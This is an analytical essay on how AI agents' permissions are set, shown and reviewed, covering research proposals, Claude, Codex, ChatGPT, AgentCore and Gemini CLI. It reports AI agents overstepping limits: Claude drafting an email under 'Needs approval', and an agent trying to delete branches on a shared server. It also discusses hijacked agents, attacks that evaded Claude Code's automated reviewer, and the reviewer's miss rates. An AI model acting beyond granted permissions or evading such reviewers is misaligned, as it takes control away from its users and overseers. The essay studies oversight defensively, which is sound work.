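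FORGE is the Datalog system by Palumbo and colleagues, and IsolateGPT keeps the apps that an agent uses separate from one another. With IsolateGPT, the rule matches Ana's choice exactly, but it can only be as specific as the options she is given. In ten of the 21 proposals, a language model predicts the rules or translates the user's words into them, so Ana would have to read the rules to know what they allow.

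Three aims are common among the proposals but rarely combined. By Michael and Roesner's count, 12 of the 21 try to reduce the user's effort, 11 base their rules on formal methods, and 12 enforce those rules deterministically. They conclude that none fully achieves all three. Their own lists seem to contradict this, because FORGE appears under every aim. They had reviewed an earlier version of that system before FORGE came out, so perhaps they reached the conclusion without it.

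It also wouldn't be enough for Ana, because a system could achieve all three without showing her how it translated her words. No one has formally verified the enforcement code of any of the 21 systems either.

### Five products in May and June 2026

The products were the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (an agent for work on a person's own computer), OpenAI's Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Michael and Roesner set up new accounts and gave the agents access to a test mailbox or folder where the product allowed it. They tried tasks under each available setting, then withdrew access and checked whether the agent could still use the mailbox or folder. They couldn't see the products' internal rules, so their findings describe what a careful user would have noticed at the time.

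Users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and automated review that they could neither inspect nor adjust. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval every time an action needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings. Chat mode needed permission to open Gmail, but agent mode opened it without asking, so users who expected the same prompt in both modes would have been wrong.

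In the Claude chatbot, users could set each action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log confirms that the call required no approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the researchers' request, though a model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

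A draft does little harm, and the researchers may well have asked for it, but the "Needs approval" label is a problem. If Ana chooses it to catch actions she didn't foresee, she needs a prompt even when a model thinks her request already covers the action. The user couldn't turn this review off without blocking the tool.

In the Claude Cowork app, users couldn't revoke a session's permission to read or delete files in a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the history and still had it when reopened. As far as the researchers could tell, the only ways to revoke it permanently were to use the operating system's own controls, if it had any, or to uninstall the app. Michael and Roesner also cite Zhang and Wang's review of 18 web agents, which found missing or deceptive options for revoking access, so Cowork was probably not unusual.

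Codex was clearer about who was reviewing. Its automated review had its own setting, which was off by default and easy to turn off again. But the setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't let a model review file edits while reviewing payments herself.

Most of the products let people change settings over time, which only six of the 21 research proposals clearly allow. But the sample included only five products from two companies, and agents can behave differently from one run to the next.

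### Since the survey, automated review has become the default in Claude

Anthropic introduced automated review in Claude Code as an optional preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments, where mistakes can do less damage. In August 2026 it became the default for most individual and team customers. According to *Permission modes* in Anthropic's current manual, recent versions start in auto mode on every plan when someone opens Claude Code in a terminal or VS Code, unless another setting overrides this.

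The same change has reached Anthropic's other products. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again for individual and team plans. In June, the chatbot sometimes used automated review even when the label indicated that it would prompt the user. Openly presenting automated review as the default, as Anthropic now does, is more honest, but users who accept the default will see fewer individual decisions than before.

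The October announcement doesn't mention the "Needs approval" label or the folder permissions that users couldn't revoke in Cowork, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has fixed either problem. The survey's findings are evidence only about the months when the researchers tested the apps. OpenAI has also changed its reviewer. In a footnote to its August comparison of the two companies' products, Anthropic says a new version of Codex's automated review had come out the week before.

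#### What a Claude Code user can see

Claude Code displays the current mode in a status bar, such as "auto mode on". The first time it starts in auto mode by default, it shows a notice with a link to the manual. Users can switch back to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut or make it their permanent default, and a company's administrators can disable auto mode for everyone.

Switching to auto mode is just as easy. According to Anthropic, many permission prompts include an option that approves the current command and turns on auto mode. The dialog for approving a plan has a similar option. Someone tired of prompts can therefore change who reviews the rest of the session while answering a question about one command.

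The manual also describes what Anthropic's reviewing model should block, including actions that go beyond the user's request, affect unfamiliar systems, or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. By default, the model trusts the folder the agent is working in and the code repositories configured for it when the session began. It does not trust repositories the agent adds later, so a hijacked agent can't get around this limit by adding one. Users can list other repositories, storage and web domains for the model to trust.

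If a user writes a rule that denies an action or always requires a prompt for it, Claude Code applies that rule before the model reviews anything. A deny rule works in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts. Rules that allow actions are less dependable because auto mode suspends the broadest ones, such as `Bash(python:*)`.

Claude Code returns to manual approval after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. According to Claude Almanac's unofficial guide, *Auto mode*, users get a notification for each blocked action and can retry it from a "Recently denied" list and approve it by hand.

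### Amazon's rules are readable, but by the developer

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a platform companies use to build their own agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, developers can write rules in Cedar or Dogwood, or describe them in English and have the system generate candidate policies in Cedar. Software then checks the candidates against the tools' definitions and looks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. Developers can correct the candidates before they take effect.

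AgentCore enforces the rules outside the agent's code, on every call that goes through its gateway, and logs each decision. Of the products here, it comes closest to letting someone read exactly what an agent may do. But Ana would benefit directly only if she were the developer. If she used an agent that her bank had built on AgentCore, the bank's staff could read the Cedar rules and the logs, but she would see only what the bank chose to show her. This may be reasonable for rules that protect the bank, but it doesn't help her find out whether the agent can make a payment she wouldn't want.

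Some of these rules are also less predictable than they look. A Dogwood rule is formal, but it can use a score that a model in another service produces at the time of the call, such as an estimate of how likely a request is to contain an attack. A developer can read "block the call if the score is above 0.8" without being able to tell which calls will score above 0.8.

### Conseca in Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has both hand-written and generated rules. The hand-written rules are in text files that the user can open and edit. Each one allows an action, denies it or requires the agent to ask the user first. The author of a rule that denies an action can add a message, such as "Deletion is permanent", that both the agent and the user receive. The user can then read the author's own reason for the rule, so a model doesn't have to reconstruct it.

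Users can also create lasting permissions by answering a prompt. Google added saved "Always Allow" decisions to Gemini CLI in December 2025, according to the *Gemini CLI release notes*. The option to allow an action in all future sessions is now off by default. Another setting, also off by default, preselects that option for low-risk tools in folders the user trusts. With both settings on, a user could create a permanent rule just by pressing Enter.

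Gemini CLI generates policies through an optional setting named after Conseca. Google's *Gemini CLI settings (/settings command)* lists it as "Enable Context-Aware Security", and Gemini CLI must restart before a change takes effect. The same list has options to show line numbers, memory use, citations and the model's thinking, but none to show the generated policy. A programmer might be able to find the policy in a log, but the settings offer no way to read or approve it before the task starts.

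A user of Tsai and Bagdasarian's prototype could at least have read the patterns and their rationales. Gemini CLI users can choose whether to have contextual policies, but apparently can't choose what the policies contain.

Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* describes controls that let business customers' administrators impose security policies on developers' agents. Developers can't override these policies. Administrators can also require approval before an agent runs a terminal command.

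The table compares these products. The entries for the Claude chatbot, Cowork and Codex describe what Michael and Roesner observed between May and July 2026, and the other entries are based on the companies' more recent documentation.

| Product | Who writes the rules? | Can the user read them before the task? | Does it explain denials? | Can the user withdraw permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
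| Claude chatbot | The user chooses settings, but a model sometimes approves actions | Only the settings | Not reported | Yes |
| Claude Cowork | The user grants access to folders | Only the prompts that ask for access | Not reported | Not in the app, for old sessions |
| Codex | The user answers prompts or turns on a reviewing model | Only whether the reviewer is on | Not reported | She can turn the reviewer off |
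| Claude Code, auto mode | A model decides, within firm rules set by the user or company | The firm rules and a general description | The agent receives a reason | Yes, by editing rules or changing modes |
| Bedrock AgentCore | A developer, sometimes with a model's help | Only if the developer shows them to her | The company has a log | Only through the developer |
| Gemini CLI, written rules | Google, the user or an administrator | Yes, for her own rules | Yes, if the rule includes a message | Yes, except for an administrator's rules |
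| Gemini CLI, Conseca setting | A model, from each request | The settings offer no way to do so | The settings mention no explanation | She can turn the feature off |

### A visible setting can hide the policy

A setting shows the user who or what decides whether an action runs, but she may need to see the policy to know what the decision will be. Sometimes the setting is enough. If an action is set to "Blocked", she knows that it won't run. If the setting is "Auto mode on", she knows only that a model will decide, so she doesn't know P, the set of calls the policy permits.

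Suppose Ana wants to know whether an agent could pay Birch $200 during the next task. With a Cedar rule, she or someone who can read Cedar can work out the answer in advance. With automated review, she can read that the model blocks actions beyond her request. This general description is useful, but she can't tell from it whether the model will block this payment as going beyond "sort out this month's bills".

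In recent versions of Claude Code, users can choose which model reviews commands and check a log to see which model handled a command. Even with these more detailed settings, a programmer could know exactly which model is reviewing and still be unable to predict what it will allow.

The decisions can also change while the setting stays the same. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past Claude Code's reviewer, Anthropic strengthened it. On a separate set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The update was an improvement overall, but a user who had seen the old version block one of the attacks that the new one missed could no longer rely on that protection, and the setting would still have read "auto mode on". If a written policy changed in this way, a solver could at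 least compare the two versions.

Explanations of denials can't fully replace seeing the policy, because they help Ana only when a rule is too strict. If the reviewer wrongly allows a payment, there is no denial to explain. A record of approved actions, like the one AgentCore keeps for companies, would let her find the mistake, but only after the payment had gone through.

Even a policy that the user can read may not be the one in force. Gemini CLI warns people not to use underscores in the names of the servers that supply its tools, because the program can misread those names, and security rules may then fail silently. If Ana called her accounting server `my_books` and wrote a rule to block its payment tool, the rule could look correct and never apply. To find out, she would have to ask the agent to make a harmless payment, such as one cent to her own account, and see whether the program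 blocked it.

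## When is trusting the generator better than checking its work?

Ana won't test her rules by sending herself one cent before every task, and she would struggle to read most of the formats they might be written in. She may be better off not checking them at all. Tiffany and colleagues think a good design can make that safe. They say their results with Sapien, the policy language for sequences of tool calls, suggest that today's models can provide strong protection "without humans writing or auditing policies".

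They acknowledge that restraining one language model with rules from another may seem circular, but they defend it on three grounds. First, the generator reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker cannot reach it. Second, turning a request into rules is a narrower job than carrying the request out, without a long series of steps over which the model can drift or improvise. Third, ordinary code enforces the finished rules, whatever the agent reads later. They compare this to a traditional program that uses the command the user typed to determine which privileges it needs, gives up the rest, and only then opens untrusted data.

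The argument also requires the policy to match what the user intended. Tiffany and colleagues call this the policy integrity "invariant", a condition that must always hold, but they describe it as informal. The premises make a match more likely but don't guarantee it.

### Requests that strain the argument

The first premise looks sound for a request like "Pay my Acme invoice", and Anthropic's experience with its automated reviewer gives the premise some indirect support. That reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. When Anthropic tried including those, the reviewer got worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's request. But if the agent cancels a job called abc123 and the user never mentioned that name, then without the tool output, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or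 made it up.

The case for trusting the generator is weaker when it depends on a tool's documentation. Tiffany and colleagues assume that tools behave as documented, but if Ana installs an accounting tool with a misleading description, the generator will write rules that suit the description and not what the tool actually does.

When Sapien's generator reads tasks from an outside document, such as Bob's to-do page, its input is no longer limited to the user's own words. Tiffany and colleagues defend this as delegation by Bob. They add that an attacker who can edit the list doesn't need to trick a model, because he can add a task himself.

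This is convincing if only Bob can edit the page. If Ana asks her agent to do whatever a supplier's latest email requests, she probably means things like confirming a delivery date. A human assistant who found a request for $5,000 in that email would ask her first. Treating the email as part of her request removes that unstated limit, so a generator that translates the email perfectly will permit the payment. Tiffany and colleagues' answer doesn't affect their security scores, however, because their tests assumed the worst about such policies.

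Sapien permits every valid reading of an unclear request. If Ana's inbox has messages from two people named Bob and she writes "reply to Bob", the agent may reply to either, even if one is a stranger who chose the name to get the reply. "Handle my inbox" permits far more. Anthropic's reviewer instead treats whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorized. When a user at the company asked an agent to "clean up old branches", it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The reviewer should block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. This narrow reading is safer, but it will sometimes block what the user wanted.

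Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask about unclear requests before writing the policy. Models don't do this very reliably. *Ambig-DS* (2026) tested data-science agents on tasks with missing information. Agents encouraged to ask questions asked many unnecessary ones too, while those told to ask sparingly often chose one reading without mentioning it. *AM-Bench* (2026) likewise found that agents complied less well when a task's constraints were unclear, and seldom asked about them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a little more encouraging. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments. These findings all concern agents, so a policy generator might do better or worse.

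Ana can remove much of the vagueness from her request herself. *AM-Bench* advises users to state which data the agent may access, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval. Typing "Pay Acme's October invoice, $180, once" takes a few seconds and may protect her more than checking a policy generated from "sort out Acme". The advice follows from the benchmark's findings, but the researchers did not test whether following it helps.

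**Mistaken requests.** If a user names the wrong file to delete, Sapien will permit the deletion, and Tiffany and colleagues say it is not meant to catch such errors. Reviewing each action with a model may not help either. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agent defenses leave open, tried to get Claude Code's auto mode to judge particular tool calls. When the user's own input contained the instruction to make a call, auto mode allowed every call in the test. It apparently treated the instruction as authorization, which is usually correct but doesn't protect a user who has typed the wrong name.

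Reading the policy would help the user only if it contained information that her request didn't. If she asked to delete budget.xlsx by mistake, the policy "The agent may delete budget.xlsx" just repeats the mistake. Adding "last edited this morning" might make her stop.

**Translation errors.** The second premise says only that one job is easier than another, and the easier job can still go wrong often. Frontier models got only about a third of Zhou and colleagues' Cedar requirements entirely right. Still, a bad policy doesn't move any money unless the agent also misbehaves. Suppose the policy is too broad in one task in ten and the agent misbehaves in one task in a hundred. If the two are unrelated, both happen in one task in a thousand.

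Errors in the policy and errors by the agent may well be related. In Tiffany and colleagues' tests, the same model wrote the policy and carried out the task. If it takes "refund the difference" to mean the full price, the policy will allow the wrong amount and the agent will pay it. The generator is therefore a better safeguard against a hijacked agent than against a misunderstanding, although an attacker who has found a common gap in generated policies will aim for it.

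Rules that are too strict at least fail visibly. Sapien reports a blocked call to the agent instead of the user, and on the long Toolathlon tasks the agent got past 84% of blocks within one retry. On the shorter AgentDojo tasks, only 17 of 54 blocked calls led to an allowed one, and 11 of the 20 affected tasks failed. Most of those blocks stopped the action the user had asked for, such as changing a scheduled payment, so the agent had no other way to complete the task.

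The third premise, deterministic enforcement, is the strongest, but it applies only once the policy exists. If the policy allows a wrong payment, the enforcer will let it through every time. Deterministic enforcement also depends on having narrow tools. A rule for `send_money` can fix the recipient and the amount, but a tool that runs any Python code has a single argument that could do almost anything. Tiffany and colleagues excluded one such tool from their Toolathlon tests before running any generator.

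*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* raises the more basic objection that the trusted part of a system should be predictable. A model that writes policies has no precise specification against which anyone could prove its output correct. This is true, and Tiffany and colleagues accept that their guarantee holds only relative to the generated policy. Trusting a generator means relying on its error rate, as people do with accountants and spam filters. That rate has to be lower than the error rate of the person who would otherwise check its policies.

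### Harm in sessions already flagged for review

The closest thing to a real-world comparison comes from Anthropic, which took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had consented. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a change the user could easily reverse, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible damage to a whole company.

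Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under automated review. Anthropic found a lower rate under automated review at every severity level it tested.

The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the share of all sessions that end in harm could be quite different. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 3,000 of the automated ones. At Anthropic's rates, 63 of the manual sessions and 72 of the automated ones would be harmful. Automated review has the higher overall rate of harm whenever the systems flag automated sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen if sessions without interruptions run longer and contain more actions. The systems could also flag automated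 sessions less often than manual ones, in which case the percentages would make automated review look worse than it is.

Users also chose between automated review, which was still optional in those months, and manual approval. Anthropic had advised against relying on automated review for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice did their most dangerous work with manual approval, and mistakes in that work were more likely to reach severity 7.

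The grading may also be unreliable, because the grader had to judge what the user had asked for, and Anthropic's reviewer had misjudged that in most of the misses the company examined. If the grader misread the same phrases, it would have treated some of the reviewer's failures as requested actions and left them out of the 2.4%. Conversely, some people who approved a deletion by hand may have known what they were doing, even though they hadn't explicitly asked for it. Anthropic gives neither the number of sessions nor a margin of error, so it is hard to say how much of the gap might be chance.

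The result fits the company's controlled experiment, in which testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated reviewer blocked 89%. Together, the two findings are decent evidence against relying on routine manual approval. They are weaker evidence about policy generators, because a reviewer sees the specific deletion command it is judging, whereas a generator has to decide in advance which deletions to allow. Testing whether reading policies helps would require randomly assigning users to read them or not, then comparing the harm in each group.

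### When is reading a policy worth the time?

Without such an experiment, Ana can at least work out what would have to be true for reading to pay. Let q be the chance that a policy has a fault that will cause a loss if nobody catches it, and L the size of that loss. Let d be the share of such faults that she would catch, and c the cost of her time. Reading then prevents an average loss of q × d × L per policy. It costs her c, plus r, the average cost of rejecting sound policies by mistake. Review pays when:

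q × d × L > c + r

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any study. If q is 2% and L is $500, an unread policy costs Ana $10 on average. If reading it takes $0.50 worth of her time and she never rejects a sound policy, she breaks even by catching 5% of the harmful faults, because 5% of $10 is $0.50. If she also rejects one sound policy in 20, at a cost of $4 each time in delay and repeated work, that adds about $0.20 per policy. She then has to catch 7% to break even.

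Whether she should check a policy depends more on the average loss if she doesn't, q × L, than on how well she reads. Checking costs her $0.50 a policy. For paying a $5,000 bill, with the same q, she breaks even if she catches 0.5% of the bad policies, so even a poor reader should check. For a summary of her mail, q might be 0.1% and L $20, which makes the average loss two cents, so checking isn't worthwhile even for a perfect reader.

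The q in this formula is much smaller than the error rates from the Cedar and Rego studies, because most faults never cause any harm. Nobody has measured d for ordinary people reading generated policies. If Ana's d fell from about 17% to 5%, as it did for Anthropic's testers with permission prompts, reviewing would go from worthwhile to break-even.

Because d falls with repetition, the value of reading one policy depends on how many others she reads. Suppose she gives her agent 50 tasks a day. Ten involve payments and have a harmful fault 8% of the time, while the other 40 have one 0.5% of the time. The average is still 2%. Keep L at $500 and c at $0.50, and again ignore wrong rejections:

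| Policies she reads | Share of faults caught (d) | Loss prevented per day | Cost of reading | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 4% | $20 | $25 | −$5 |
| The 10 with payments | 4% | $16 | $5 | $11 |
| The 10 with payments | 15% | $60 | $5 | $55 |

She gains from skipping the other 40 even if she reads no more carefully than before. If having fewer to read also raises d to 15%, she gains five times as much.

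Software can change the other terms. Answering a counterexample such as "May the agent pay Birch $200?" takes less time than reading a policy, and it probably also raises d. A more precise request lowers q.

The formula treats a 2% chance of losing $500 as equal to a certain loss of $10, which is reasonable for losses Ana can absorb. If one payment could close her shop, she should be more cautious than the average loss implies. The value of q can also change once attackers learn which policies nobody reads.

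### What accuracy can't settle

Even if a generator predicted Ana's wishes correctly every time, she would still not have given permission for anything, just as a friend who guesses her opinions correctly may not sign contracts for her. She can give general permission, as people do when they let an accountant file their taxes, but she needs to know roughly what she has handed over and be able to take it back. The Gemini CLI setting that generates policies without displaying them lets her take it back but gives her little idea of what she has handed over.

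An approval button doesn't necessarily solve this. If Ana approves ten lines of Cedar that she can't read, her consent is on record even though she has little idea what she consented to. If a payment later goes wrong, the company that supplied the agent can point out that she approved the rule. This kind of review shifts the blame onto her while hardly reducing the risk.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* expects an authorized user, administrator or developer to establish the policy. When a policy is generated, it is unclear which of them established it, because the developer chose the generator, the administrator switched it on, and Ana typed the request. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* mentions scholars' concern that accountability becomes harder to trace as AI systems act on their own. A log of who could have read each policy before it took effect would help trace accountability,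 even if people rarely read the policies.

Ana also has preferences that no generator can predict, because only she knows them. She may be in a dispute with Acme and want to hold back payment of its invoice, yet ask the agent to "pay this month's bills" out of habit. Training a better model won't reveal the dispute. Tiffany and colleagues similarly argue that the right threshold for confirmation depends on how much risk the user tolerates, which the request doesn't specify. Even a brief, inexpert check by Ana can therefore catch mistakes that an expert would miss after careful reading.

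### Who should do the checking?

Ana isn't the only candidate, and the others know things that she doesn't.

| Reviewer | Knows best | Usually doesn't know | Natural time to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | What she wants from this task | The policy language and the enforcer | Before a risky task |
| Developer | How the tools and the enforcer work | What each user wants | When building templates or the generator |
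| Administrator | The organization's rules | The details of one person's task | When setting limits for everyone |
| Outside expert | Common security faults | The user's private circumstances | Afterwards, from logs |

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a user may misunderstand a permission prompt, an administrator may write a policy that allows too much, and a developer may introduce a bug into the enforcer. Each may also assume that one of the others has checked.

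Tsai and Bagdasarian allow for later audits of logged policies. An audit comes too late to protect the task the policy was written for, but it can show how often the generator goes wrong, which Ana can't estimate from her own few tasks. If an expert examines 300 randomly chosen policies and finds no harmful faults, the true rate of harmful faults is probably below 1%. That assumes the expert would recognize them, which can be hard when a fault depends on what the user wanted. Auditing Ana's policies would also expose her customers' names and addresses to the expert.

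#### Review by security engineers

*Policy-as-Prompt* gives an example of expert review in a company. A model reads an application's design documents and code and picks out sentences that set security rules, such as a rule that a personnel assistant may use only resolved cases from one portal. A second model checks each rule. The system then adds examples of compliant and forbidden behavior and produces two readable prompts, one for judging the application's inputs and one for judging its outputs. Security engineers can approve the prompts, request changes to the wording, or reject them, in which case someone has to fix the source material.

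*Policy-as-Prompt* tried this on two internal applications, one for human resources and one for a security operations center, and compared the extracted rules for each with a reference policy written by security engineers. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the rules for the human resources application and 19.4% for the security operations one. The engineers who reviewed the generated prompts still deployed both after minimal changes, and the paper reports that this saved the security team time.

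It is hard to tell how good the review was, because the evaluation scored the drafts and the finished prompts but not the faults the engineers caught. The missing rules may have been unimportant, or the prompts may have covered them in more general terms. Or the engineers, like other readers, may have judged the rules in front of them and not noticed the absent ones.

Even if people reviewed these policies perfectly, many errors would remain, because the language model that enforces them from the approved prompt makes mistakes. On 100 test inputs and 100 test outputs for each application, GPT-4o made the right decision 68% to 73% of the time. *Policy-as-Prompt* presents this kind of enforcement as a useful first line of defense, with people checking unclear cases. The models tested are all old now, so current ones would probably score higher.

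Having engineers review the prompts makes more sense here than it would for Ana's refund, because the prompts stay in use for many requests and one careful reading serves them all. For a policy that lasts five minutes, an expert's time is better spent on the generator, its templates and the outer limits that apply to every task.

### Keeping people for the decisions that matter most

Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to combine generated policies with expert-written rules and to ask the user to confirm high-risk actions, such as unlocking a door. Tiffany and colleagues also leave room for a confirmation step after Sapien allows a call. In these designs the user trusts the generator with most decisions and reviews a few that are hard to undo.

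Irreversible calls may be rare enough for a person to approve each one. Anthropic had a model classify 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, someone whose agent makes 1,000 calls would see about eight prompts. Ana would probably see more, because nearly half of the calls in the sample were for software engineering, while her shop relies on payments and emails to customers. The 0.8% figure also depends on a model's guesses about each call's consequences, often made with little information about the surrounding system.

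Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a promotional account of how customers use the product, describes an engineer, Kai, who uses automated review for all his own code but checks each comment himself when Claude Code reviews a colleague's work on his behalf. Experienced Claude Code users let it run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching. That may be true, but while an interruption can stop a slow command midway, it can't reverse a payment.

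A mixed design needs a reliable way to stop the agent at the right moments. *DelegationBench* (2026) gave models from five families a standing policy and a task, and let them act or ask. When the policy required approval, the models acted without it in only 2 of 600 cases. When the policy let them act, they handled 73.5% of cases correctly, or 95.3% when three flawed task templates are excluded. So models can follow an "ask first" rule well when they are given one. But a hijacked agent can't be relied on to follow it, so the enforcer should do the stopping.

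Fixed prohibitions can cover the worst cases. Anthropic's reviewer is now designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, and companies can add their own prohibitions. These prohibitions can protect people from their own mistaken requests, which generated policies and ordinary reviews of actions don't do well.

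The confirmation could also come earlier, when the generator writes the policy. Ordinary code could compare the policy with Ana's payment history and prompt her to confirm only if the policy permits something unusual, such as a payment to an account she has never paid or an amount larger than any before. She would see the recipient and the limit before the agent read anything an attacker might have written. She wouldn't need to understand the policy language, and no model would have to judge what is dangerous. But someone still has to choose what counts as unusual. Ana has already sent Ben one $40 refund, so a second one to the same account would go through without a prompt.
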